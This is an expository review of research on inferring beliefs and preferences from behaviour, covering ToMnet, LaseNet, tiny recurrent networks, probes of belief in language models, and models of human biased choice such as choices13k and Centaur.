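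Tests of this kind can only detect beliefs that soon affect behaviour. If the walker on the small grid believes that the noodle stall has changed owners but would eat there anyway, predictions of the walker's steps will not reveal that belief.

### Training on reported beliefs

To get explicit statements, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents' own networks an extra output. At every step, the agent reported where it thought each of the five objects was, counting the subgoal, by giving a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. For each object, the loss is

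loss = −Σ b(s) ln b̂(s)

where b(s) is the probability the agent reported for square s, and b̂(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it. Suppose that after an unseen swap, the agent gives 90% to the object's old square and 10% to its new one. If ToMnet predicts exactly that, the loss is 0.33. If it gives 90% to the new square, where the object really is, the loss is 2.08. Training therefore penalises the network for outputting the facts when the agent believes something else.

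ToMnet learned to predict that a swap would change an agent's report if the agent could see it, and would not if the agent couldn't. It also learned that agents with larger windows would update their beliefs about more distant objects, again with a soft boundary. With an information bottleneck, the character embedding also separated the agents by how far they could see. It clearly separated blind agents from those with windows of three by three squares, but barely separated seven by seven from nine by nine. Agents with the two larger windows behave so similarly that their past episodes give little evidence of which window they have.

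The same internal state produced both an agent's reports and its policy, but the reports did not influence the policy. An agent could in principle report that an object was on the left while walking to the right to get it, and ToMnet would learn to predict both. ToMnet's belief output therefore predicts what the agent would report, which may differ from the information that guides the agent's behaviour.

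Rabinowitz and colleagues give two reasons why the method will probably not scale in this form. First, training requires access to other agents' beliefs, and people reveal theirs only occasionally, mostly by talking. The researchers suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, since it has some access to them, though such data could be biased and noisy. Second, no network can predict someone's beliefs about everything. Even this small maze required 610 probabilities, 122 for each object. The network also predicts the objects separately, so it cannot represent a belief such as "either nothing has moved or the blue and pink objects have changed places". The researchers suggest learning a compact embedding of the agent's beliefs and using it to answer particular questions when they arise.

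### Training on simulated minds

In *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) get their labels from simulation. They run a psychological theory, written as a program, on the same task that the real subjects perform, and record the simulated choices and the hidden variables that produced them. They train a network called LaseNet to infer the hidden variables from the choices, then apply it to the real subjects.

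A typical hidden variable is a subject's estimate of how much an option pays, which is a belief in the ordinary sense because it may be wrong. In the simplest theory, the estimate Q changes after each reward r by a fraction α of the surprise:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose Q is 0.5 and α is 0.3. A reward of 1 raises Q to 0.65, and a failure after that lowers it to 0.455. The simulated subject then chooses by the Boltzmann rule with parameter β.

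The standard approach is to find the values of α and β that make the observed choices most probable, and then calculate Q trial by trial. This works when the probability of the choices is easy to compute. But in one of the tasks, three coloured arrows each point left or right, and the subject has to learn which colour to follow. If two arrows point left and the subject presses left, the observer cannot tell which of the two the subject followed, and the next update of Q depends on which one it was. With two possibilities on every trial, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 trials.

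LaseNet avoids this calculation by learning from simulated examples. It reads the sequence of choices and rewards both forwards and backwards, so its estimate for each trial can also use what the subject did later. In the main tests, the researchers trained each network on up to 9,000 simulated subjects with 720 trials each and tested it on 1,000 more. The table compares LaseNet with standard methods; lower errors and higher accuracies are better.

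| Simulated subject | Hidden variable | LaseNet | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the values of two options | Value of the chosen option (error) | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Learns values but sometimes chooses at random | Value of the chosen option (error) | 0.141 | 0.164 |
| Follows one of three arrows | Value of the chosen arrow (error) | 0.122 | 0.405 |
| Follows one of three arrows | Which arrow (accuracy) | 92.3% | 71.5% |
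| Uses one of 24 rules, with noisy updating | Current rule (accuracy) | 54.7% | 45% |
| Is attentive, or biased to the left or right | Current state (accuracy) | 84.3% | 83.2% |

The gains are largest in the arrow task, even though Pan and colleagues gave the standard method, a particle filter, the true parameter values there. Some of the advantage may come from hindsight, since a particle filter normally works forwards through the trials. A psychologist analysing a finished experiment can also use hindsight, but an assistant that has to respond to someone in the middle of a task can't.

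The simulations have to resemble the subjects. LaseNet handled unfamiliar values of β better when the training subjects' values were spread evenly over a wide range than when most were near the middle. A wrong theory is a harder problem. Accuracy fell significantly when Pan and colleagues applied a model with four attention states to simulated subjects that had only three. LaseNet also gives no measure of its own uncertainty and cannot detect that a subject is unlike any in its training data. A bias missing from the simulations will therefore make its estimates wrong, as it would an inverse planner's.

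Pan and colleagues present the method for people as well as animals, but their real data came from two groups of mice, of 48 and 37 animals. LaseNet's results were similar to those of standard methods. In the second group, for example, the two methods' estimates of how often the mice chose the right-hand side in each attention state differed by only 0.037 on average. But both methods assume the same theory of how the mice behave, and there was no independent record of the mice's attention to compare the results with. The agreement therefore shows that the network can replace the older calculation, but not whether mice really have these states. Pan and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of the states in reaction times and pupil size.

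### Networks small enough to read

A network can also be fitted to the real subjects' choices without any theory, and interpreted afterwards. *Disentangled behavioral representations* (Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2019) summarises each person in a few numbers, which serve as a character embedding. One network computes the embedding from the person's choices. A second network, like the hypernetwork of Nguyen and colleagues, turns the embedding into the weights of a recurrent network that predicts those choices.

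Two extra terms in the loss make the embedding easier to interpret. One encourages every dimension to carry information about behaviour, and the other encourages the dimensions to have different effects. Ideally, changing the value of one dimension would make the simulated person explore more, while changing another would make them repeat their last choice more often. Researchers can then vary one dimension at a time and see how the simulated behaviour changes. They still have to interpret each effect, because a dimension that controls only repetition could reflect habit, caution or a strong belief that the last choice was good.

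Dezfouli and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on choices by people with psychiatric disorders. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper found the architecture novel and agreed that it separated the factors behind the data, but thought the experiments were limited. In a related paper, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) fitted recurrent networks to repeated choices between two options by 34 people with unipolar depression, 33 with bipolar depression and 34 healthy controls. The networks predicted choices better than standard reinforcement-learning models. To interpret the networks, the researchers chose sequences of actions and rewards, fed them in and observed how the predictions changed.

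Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used much smaller networks, often with only one to four units. Each unit holds one number, which changes from trial to trial according to the subject's last action, its outcome and the current values of the units. They fitted a separate network to each subject, using eight datasets and six tasks in which the subject had to learn which options paid. In the animal tasks, they compared the networks with more than 30 established models, and a tiny network always predicted better than any of those models with the same number of changing variables. Two units were enough for monkeys learning which of two options currently paid more often.

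With so few units, a graph can show everything the network does. Its horizontal axis is the subject's current preference,

L = ln [P(option 1) / P(option 2)]

which is 0 when the subject is indifferent and 1.39 when it chooses option 1 80% of the time. The vertical axis shows how much L changes after the next trial. Each combination of choice and reward produces its own curve, and different theories predict different curves. For example, a Bayesian subject who knows that exactly one option is good at a time will treat a failure of option 1 as a success for option 2. A simpler learner just becomes less sure of option 1 and drifts towards indifference. The one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices behaved like the simpler learner.

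The graphs also suggested habits that the established models did not include. In the two-unit network for the same monkey, the value of an option that failed moved towards the value of the other option, whereas most models with forgetting would move it towards zero. Suppose that the options are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the monkey, and the better one keeps failing. If its value moves towards 0.4, the monkey will end up indifferent, rather than coming to prefer the other option as it would if the value fell towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, the model predicted almost as well as the network. This is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly, since they tested the rule outside the network.

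They also tested the method on artificial subjects that followed known strategies. The best networks had as many units as the true strategy had variables, and matched its predictions. In another case, researchers had earlier concluded from an artificial agent's choices that it planned with a model of the task, but the graphs showed internal changes that looked more like Bayesian inference. Either process can produce the same pattern of choices, so a behavioural test alone could not have distinguished them.

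The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. A tiny network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to beat the established models, and the people in these experiments did only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the subjects together and used its predictions to train a small one for each subject. These predictions are much more informative than the recorded choices because they estimate the probability of each option, such as a 73% chance of going left, rather than only showing which one was chosen. For one representative mouse, this method reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

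The researchers applied this approach to three human tasks, with 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants. The best networks had between 5 and 20 units, too many to show in one graph, though networks with two to four units still beat established models of the same size. To interpret the networks, the researchers used regression to approximate the change in each preference as a weighted sum of the current preferences. They found, for instance, that a reward for one option sometimes reduced the value of the others. This approximation leaves out whatever a weighted sum cannot capture, and it may leave out more of the network's behaviour as tasks become more realistic.

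Even a network of two units mixes beliefs with other influences. Every option offered the monkeys the same reward, so a preference usually reflected an estimate of which option would deliver it. But the one-unit network also had a bias towards one of the options, and L includes both the estimate and the bias. When outcomes differ in kind, like bread and noodles, L would also include how much the subject likes each one.

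### Beliefs inside language models

Graphs like these are no help with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, or with any other network of that size. Researchers study large networks with *probes*, simple classifiers that they train on a network's internal activity. A linear probe takes the activity h at some point in the network, a vector of perhaps thousands of numbers, and computes

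score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b are fitted to examples with known answers, and a positive score means "yes". If the probe gives the right answer on new examples, h contains the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. In *Mind the gap*, a critical review of deep learning and theory of mind, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend that once a probe has located a component that seems to represent a mental state, researchers remove it and test whether the network can still do the task.

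Language models are convenient for this because the experimenter writes the story and so knows what each character believes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories about someone who may or may not notice a change in their surroundings. Linear probes could predict from the models' activity whether a statement was true from the character's point of view, and whether it was true from that of a reader who knew everything. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes had found greatly changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs.

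Such a shift might improve the score only by making one type of answer more likely, so a better score does not establish that the direction stands for a particular belief. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) reports a more specific test, using stories in which two characters each change something and might not see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues ran a large language model on two such stories and copied selected internal activity from one run into the other. The answer changed in the way their account of the mechanism predicted. According to that account, the model links each character to an object and its state, and looks up the right link when asked about that character. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also uses this to retrieve what the observer has learned.

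Both studies therefore found that changing the representation changes the answer. The task was easier than ToMnet's in one respect, because the stories stated what the characters did and often what they could see. Inferring a belief from someone's movements takes an extra step, which these experiments did not test. The ability may also depend on the wording of the story. Cuzzolin cites Ullman's finding that language models failed theory-of-mind tasks after trivial changes, and says that most researchers who have studied the question are sceptical. Ullman's tests date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, but an edit that works on one family of stories still needs testing on others.

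### The shortcut objection

Aru and colleagues argue that many apparent successes in this field may come from shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answer without any inference about minds. Training rewards a network for solving the task, however it does so. In one experiment they cite, two artificial agents competed for food, and the weaker one learned to take it only when the stronger one was not watching. The weaker agent could have been taking the other's perspective, but a rule based on the other's position and direction would have worked equally well. Researchers have debated the same question for decades about chimpanzees in similar experiments.

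Their list of tasks open to shortcuts includes ToMnet's false-belief test, where the network might have used the positions of objects and the distances between them, though they say they have not shown this. For example, the rule "ignore any change more than two squares away" would give the right predictions for agents with a window of five by five squares. In this maze, the agent sees exactly what lies within a certain distance, so the test cannot distinguish the rule from an understanding of sight. A test with a screen between the agent and a nearby swap could distinguish them.

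ToMnet's other results make a rule this simple unlikely. When agents had windows of different sizes, no single distance worked, and the network had to estimate the right one from each agent's past behaviour. The version trained without swaps could not have learned a special rule for them. Predicting that the agent will return to an empty square also requires some record of where the object used to be, which a rule about which changes to ignore does not provide. These results do not exclude a more complicated shortcut. Every test used the same sort of maze and agent, so the results cannot show how far what ToMnet learned would carry over to others.

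Researchers can also test what the embedding contains by changing it. Rabinowitz and colleagues exchanged mental-state embeddings between agents, as they had done with character embeddings, and the action loss rose from 0.73 to 1.20. But the exchange replaced all 3,872 numbers at once, including any that recorded the agent's route or current subgoal. To show that the embedding contains a belief about the blue object, an experimenter would have to change that belief alone and find that the predicted route changed to match, as Prakash and colleagues did with beliefs in stories. Aru and colleagues suggest removing a component, but this test can miss information that the network contains, because a network that stores the same information in two places may do just as well after losing one of them.

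Rabinowitz and colleagues also question how much this matters. They note that people understand one another without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they judge such understanding by how useful it is for prediction and planning. On this view, ascribing a belief requires only a summary that reliably predicts what the agent will do, including its mistakes. Aru and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that adults also rely on quick rules about other minds, especially when busy, and that one form of human theory of mind may consist of such rules.

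This is more convincing the more the summary has to predict. Cuzzolin objects that pattern recognition can forecast behaviour without explaining it, and thinks a real theory of mind should help most in rare situations, where past patterns are a poor guide. Passing one false-belief test is a modest achievement by that standard. Aru and colleagues note that children who pass it still do not understand that someone can pretend to believe one thing while believing another. Aru and colleagues want researchers to train networks in open-ended environments with many different tasks, where a narrow rule would soon fail.

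To be useful, an observer must do more than forecast the next step. Suppose a helper sees the walker going east and knows that the bakery is closed. Telling the walker will make them turn round if they want bread and think the bakery is open, but it will change nothing if they already know it is closed and are walking for the exercise. The walker may have taken the same steps in either case, so an observer can predict the response only if it separates what the walker believes from what they want. ToMnet passed a simple version of this test when it correctly predicted that agents would change course after seeing a swap. The agents in that test always learned what had changed by sight, and all of them wanted to reach their favourite object.

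## Whether networks trained on human choices capture systematic irrationality

Unlike ToMnet, which learned from artificial agents, other networks have learned from people's recorded choices, sometimes millions of them. These networks can capture human irrationality in three senses. The example of the person torn between the nearby snack and the proper meal illustrates all three senses.

A network can capture a systematic bias in three senses. In *prediction*, it gives the right probability for a biased choice, such as an 80% chance that a person picks a snack over a meal when the snack is close at hand. In *transfer*, it is also right about new situations. A network trained only on choices made on the spot would have to predict that the same person, ordering in the morning, will choose the meal 73% of the time. In *separation*, one part of the network represents how much the person prefers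 the meal, another represents how strongly nearby options attract them, and an observer can read either part without the other.

A shop deciding how many snacks to stock only needs prediction. An assistant considering whether to move the snacks to a high shelf also needs transfer, because the move would change the situation, and separation, to tell whether the person would be grateful or annoyed.

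### Choices between gambles

Psychologists have long studied biased choice by asking people to pick one of two gambles, for example $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The simplest rational rule is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add up the results and take the gamble with the higher total, called its *expected value*. Both gambles in the example have an expected value of $5. *Expected utility theory* allows the second $5 to be worth less to a person than the first, so it replaces each payoff x with a utility u(x). *Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p):

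V = Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ)

If u is linear, someone who treats a 1% chance as 5% would value a ticket with a 1% chance of $100 at $5 instead of $1.

Testing such theories properly takes a lot of data, because human choices are noisy and there are many possible pairs of gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) presented choices13k, a dataset of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 pairs, collected from participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,831 of these pairs, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

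They did not simply compare a neural network with existing formulas. They kept the structure of each theory and let a network find the best curves to put into it. For expected utility theory, the model was

P(A) ∝ exp(β Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ))

which is the Boltzmann rule again, with a learned u. The prospect theory version learned π as well. A last network had no theory built in, and simply took both gambles as input and produced a probability. The table gives the share of problems in which each model favoured the gamble that most people chose.

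| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

The unconstrained network mispredicted the majority choice in 15.2% of problems, compared with 17.7% for prospect theory and 18.6% for expected utility. The gain is modest, but the baselines were strong. Their learned curves predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed for them, and none of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory.

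Most of the gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble. Both classic theories value each gamble separately. If people's choices depend on the comparison, they depart from rational choice systematically, in a way that changing u or π cannot reproduce.

To find out what the network had learned, Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where it most clearly beat the classic theories. Many involved a *dominated* gamble, whose best outcome is worse than the alternative's worst. Others set a likely loss against high uncertainty. The researchers then built the mixture of theories in the table. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one that is accurate and one that inflates small chances. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the blend of curves. For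 dominated gambles, the model does not use the curves and instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. The mixture model came within a percentage point of the unconstrained network and needed less data.

These models clearly meet the standard of prediction. They also pass a mild test of transfer. The researchers scored them on problems left out of training and found similar results with 1,000 problems and a new group of participants, but the new problems were still pairs of gambles in the same format.

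The mixture of theories also appears to separate wants, in u, from distorted probabilities, in π, but its designers imposed that division, and it does not settle which of the curves are biases. For example, the same utility curve, with extra weight on losses, can fit two different people. One is really hurt more by losing $10 than pleased by winning $10, so an assistant should respect their caution. The other overestimates how much a loss will hurt, so their caution is a mistake.

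### The same kind of choice in a laboratory

Predicting the choices of a different group of people is a tougher test of transfer for the networks. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with data from the 2015 prediction competition, in which 446 people made choices in laboratories at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Technion. They trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. The errors below are mean squared errors on test problems, multiplied by 100.

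| Network | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| The same, with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Trained on online choices | 2.01 | 1.33 |

An error of 0.53 means that the network's prediction of the share of people choosing a gamble is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and an error of 2.77 means that it is typically off by 17. The online network in the table is the unconstrained design from the 2021 study. Its error on the smaller dataset was almost four times the laboratory network's, even though it was trained on far more problems. Every other model that Thomas and colleagues trained also did worse on choices from the group it was not trained on. They call this *dataset bias*, meaning that the network has learned features of one dataset that do not hold for others of the same kind.

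To find the cause, they looked at which features of a gamble made the two networks disagree. The three that stood out all measured how clearly one gamble was better than the other. When one was clearly better, the online network predicted a more even split of choices than the other network did.

Careless participants would produce this pattern. Suppose that nobody who reads the question chooses a dominated gamble, but 30% of participants click at random. Half of the random clicks land on the worse gamble, so 15% of all answers are wrong. Thomas and colleagues modelled the online participants in roughly this way, assuming that some guessed and the rest chose as the laboratory network predicted, with a little extra noise. This model accounted for more than half of the discrepancy between the datasets and reduced the laboratory network's error on online choices from 2.77 to 1.53.

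The result complicates the mixture of theories, because dominated gambles were one of the two clues that led to it. In that model, a fixed share of people take the worse gamble, and some of them may not have been paying attention. Such guessing doesn't favour any particular kind of gamble. It also differs from Boltzmann noise, because a person who clicks without reading is wrong as often on easy problems as on hard ones, whereas Boltzmann errors become rare when one option is much better.

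An assistant trained on the online data would therefore predict too many mistakes from a careful person. If it inferred that person's preferences from their choices, it could also overestimate how strong those preferences were, since only a strong preference would produce such consistent choices in the online group. The comparison shows that a network trained on even 10,000 problems can end up describing only one group of people well. It doesn't show that the laboratory participants were rational, and noise explains only part of the gap between the datasets.

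### Games against other people

Choosing between gambles requires no theory of mind, but the best choice in a game depends on what the other player will do, so a biased player can misjudge the other player as well as the payoffs. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games between two players with two options each.

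Consider a game in which you choose A or B while your opponent chooses C or D. These are your payoffs in cents:

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 10 | 50 |
| You choose B | 20 | 30 |

If both of your opponent's options seem equally likely, A is worth 30 on average and B is worth 25, so you choose A. But suppose your opponent earns more from C whatever you do. Then you should expect C and choose B. Game theorists call the reasoning behind A level 1, because it treats the opponent as choosing at random, and the reasoning behind B level 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's.

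Zhu and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform. The 4,673 who finished each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback until the end. The researchers scored theories by *completeness*, a scale on which random guessing gets 0% and an unconstrained neural network gets 100%. The Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined level-1 thinking with random error and a dislike of risk scored 82%.

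To find out what was missing, they put small networks inside the theory, which uses the Boltzmann rule. For two options, the rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

where EU is the expected utility of an option, given what the player expects the opponent to do. In the standard theory, β is the same for every game. In the new model, a network computed β from the payoffs. In the game above, a level-1 player who doesn't mind risk favours A by 5 cents. With β = 0.2 this player chooses A 73% of the time, and with β = 0.04 only 55% of the time. When β, the player's view of the opponent's β and the depth of reasoning could all vary from game to game, completeness rose to 97%. Fixing the depth at level 2 and letting only the two kinds of noise vary still gave 96%.

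People predictably make more errors in games that are hard to think through, and difficulty affects their own choices more than their expectations about the opponent. An observer that uses one β for every situation will therefore misread people even when their mistakes are random. The researchers built an index of difficulty from features such as the number of reasoning steps a game requires and the trade-offs between its options. In a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their answers (0.24). These correlations are weak, but the network had not been trained on either measure.

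The model thus transfers to new games. These results don't show how well it would do with another population, since both experiments used Americans from the same platform. The dispute over gambles suggests that the population matters.

The model may also fail to separate errors from preferences, because it assumes that players want only their own payoff and so treats any choice that lowers it as an error. Someone who gives up 5 cents to avoid an unfair outcome will look careless. The difficulty index depends partly on how unequally a game pays the two players. Unequal games may be harder to think about, as Zhu and colleagues suppose, but some players may also have understood them and cared about fairness, a preference the model would treat as noise.

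In chess, mistakes can be distinguished from preferences because both players can be assumed to want to win. Maia, a chess network that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned from games between people and predicts the move that a player of a given skill level will make, mistakes included. Its 2024 successor, Maia-2, covers the different skill levels with a single network. Most middle-game positions have never occurred before, so predicting moves in them requires some transfer from other positions. An observer can identify the mistakes by comparing Maia's prediction with the best move according to a strong chess program. This works because the rules and the goal of chess are known, not because of anything in Maia. The method does not extend to choices such as what to eat, because no comparable program exists for them.

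### One network for many experiments

The networks for gambles and games each handle one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many kinds with Centaur, a language model they adapted to predict what people do in psychological experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

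The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They added new weights, amounting to 0.15% of the total, and trained only these. The training loss applied only to the words that recorded a human response, so training did not reward completing the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people and experiments that were not in its training data. The table shows the average loss per response (lower is better), on the same logarithmic scale as ToMnet's action loss.

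| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known type of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the response the participant chose, compared with 57% for the psychological models, which included prospect theory and several models of learning. Centaur predicted better than these models in every experiment but one. Part of the advantage may come from an uneven comparison, because Centaur can adjust to each participant using everything they have done so far, while each psychological model used one set of parameters for everybody.

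The other rows test transfer. In the second, Centaur had learned from a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In the third, its training data included tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The psychological model kept the parameters that suited a two-option task, so its loss of 0.98 is weak evidence of how well a psychologist could do after refitting it. Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning, but Centaur still improved on Llama in that domain, although its typical probability for a person's response was only 19%. A smaller version, built on a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, did well on tasks close to its training data but transferred less reliably. This suggests that much of the transfer depends on what the large model had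 learned from text before it was trained on experiments.

A network can reach a low average loss by learning people's biases, but also by learning how often they repeat themselves or make random mistakes, so the loss alone does not show which habits it has learned. Binz and colleagues therefore ran Centaur as though it were the participant, feeding its own choices back in. In a task about exploring two uncertain options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it sought out the less familiar option about as much as people did. In the spaceship task, some runs showed planning ahead, some showed simple repetition of whatever had been rewarded, and others showed a mixture. Human participants varied in the same way, and a model that reproduced only their average behaviour would not have shown this variation.

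Centaur therefore predicts choices well, and its tests cover more kinds of transfer than those of the networks for gambles or games. None of these tests addresses separation. Much of Psych-101 consists of learning and decision-making tasks in which the experimenter tells participants what to aim for, so a network can predict their choices well without working out what they want.

### Behaviour without a theory

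The title of the Centaur paper describes a model of "human cognition", and critics have objected to that phrase more than to the model's predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a category error because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people might make decisions, and the same method could fit data unrelated to cognition or to humans. On this view, the project leads towards a unified model of behaviour and away from a theory of the mind.

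Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on a non-human agent. Participants in one study had to predict either another person's moves in economic games or those of an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur was right about the person 64% of the time and about the agent 35% of the time, much like the original participants. This shows that the trained network is specific to people, but it does not answer the objection to the method, because the same model trained on the artificial agent would presumably have learned to predict that agent instead.

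*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur's supporters for tacitly assuming functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The paper argues that their version is so simple that it comes close to behaviourism, where only the outputs matter. The snack example shows why outputs are not enough. Someone who prefers the snack and someone who gives in to it against their own preference may both take it 80% of the time, and Centaur could predict both perfectly in that situation without representing any difference between them.

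The paper's best evidence about what goes on inside the network comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity in 94 people doing the spaceship task with a different story better than Llama's did, and much better than the variables of a conventional psychological model. But as with a probe, successful prediction shows only that the information is present, and two systems can contain the same information while processing it differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* likewise dismisses the general resemblance between artificial networks and brains as superficial.

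The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, so they accept that it isn't one yet. They also give an example of how a network without a theory can help people find one. Participants saw two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability, and chose the one they preferred. The language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but less well than Centaur. Its misfit score was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

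The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people were weighing the two considerations against each other rather than using one only to break ties. A formula with a weighted average scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to understand. Tiny recurrent networks fitted to individual subjects led researchers to new rules in a similar way. In both cases, researchers had to work out for themselves what regularity the network had captured.

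### What language models assume about people

Making Centaur required training Llama further on human choices. Language models might be able to predict people's choices without that step, because their ordinary training text includes a great deal about people, including much of the literature on their biases. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having five models reason step by step and then predict the choices in choices13k. The table shows how closely the models' predictions followed what people chose, and how closely they followed the rule of taking the higher expected value.

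| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the option that had the higher expected value, but the strongest models predicted that people would nearly always choose that option. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to rational choice than the smallest model's, but only somewhat closer to what people actually chose.

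The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 slightly exaggerates how much more rational the models' predictions were than people's choices. When the models reasoned step by step, they gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose alike. Real people choose differently from one another, partly because of random error. But when Liu and colleagues prompted the models to estimate what proportion of people would choose each gamble, the predictions were almost as rational.

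Answers given without step-by-step reasoning were less rational, but their irrationality differed from people's. The researchers fitted 18 behavioural models to GPT-4-Turbo's quick predictions, and the best fit was a mixture in which GPT-4-Turbo sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance like a 99% chance. People distort probabilities but rarely ignore them entirely. In another variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, and its answers came closer to what the humans had done.

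Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text may be partly the cause, because many of the mistakes in articles and books are removed before they reach the training data. Another of their results points to how people judge one another. In an earlier experiment, participants saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that uses Bayes' rule and assumes a nearly rational chooser. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with the model's and 0.97 with people's.

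The models' predictions therefore match how people expect others to choose more than how people actually choose. This error is hard to notice because a human judge who also expects others to be rational will find the predictions plausible. Gelpí and colleagues' hybrid and the household version of MindZero use a language model in place of a planner, so they risk misreading biased choices just as inverse planning does.

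Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later studies only partly show whether newer ones do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models with human participants on risky choices and found that models trained to reason chose almost rationally. But it measured the models' own choices, and a model could choose rationally while correctly predicting that people would not. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested predictions by giving GPT-4o and o1-mini each participant's age, gender, education and income and asking what that person would choose in a series of lotteries. Both models' predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the language the participants used every day.

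The same tendency appears in games. ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 picked a number between 0 and 100, and whoever came closest to half the average won. If everyone else picks at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 25. If everyone else reasons this way and picks 25, the best answer is 12.5, and perfectly logical players end up at 0. The models overestimated how much of this reasoning people do.

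A language model can still learn how people choose if it is trained on their choices. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier model fine-tuned on choices13k predicted the choices in that dataset about as well as networks designed for that task, and Centaur's gains over Llama show the same for a much wider range of tasks. Most text includes what people decided and the reasons they gave, but not how often they would have decided otherwise.

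## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a biased agent wants

Suppose a network like Centaur improved until it could predict every choice a person would make. An assistant using it would still need to know which of those choices were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The observer had to find any reasonable approximation of what the human wants. He called this version of the problem easy because it removes all practical obstacles, but he thought it was still unsolved.

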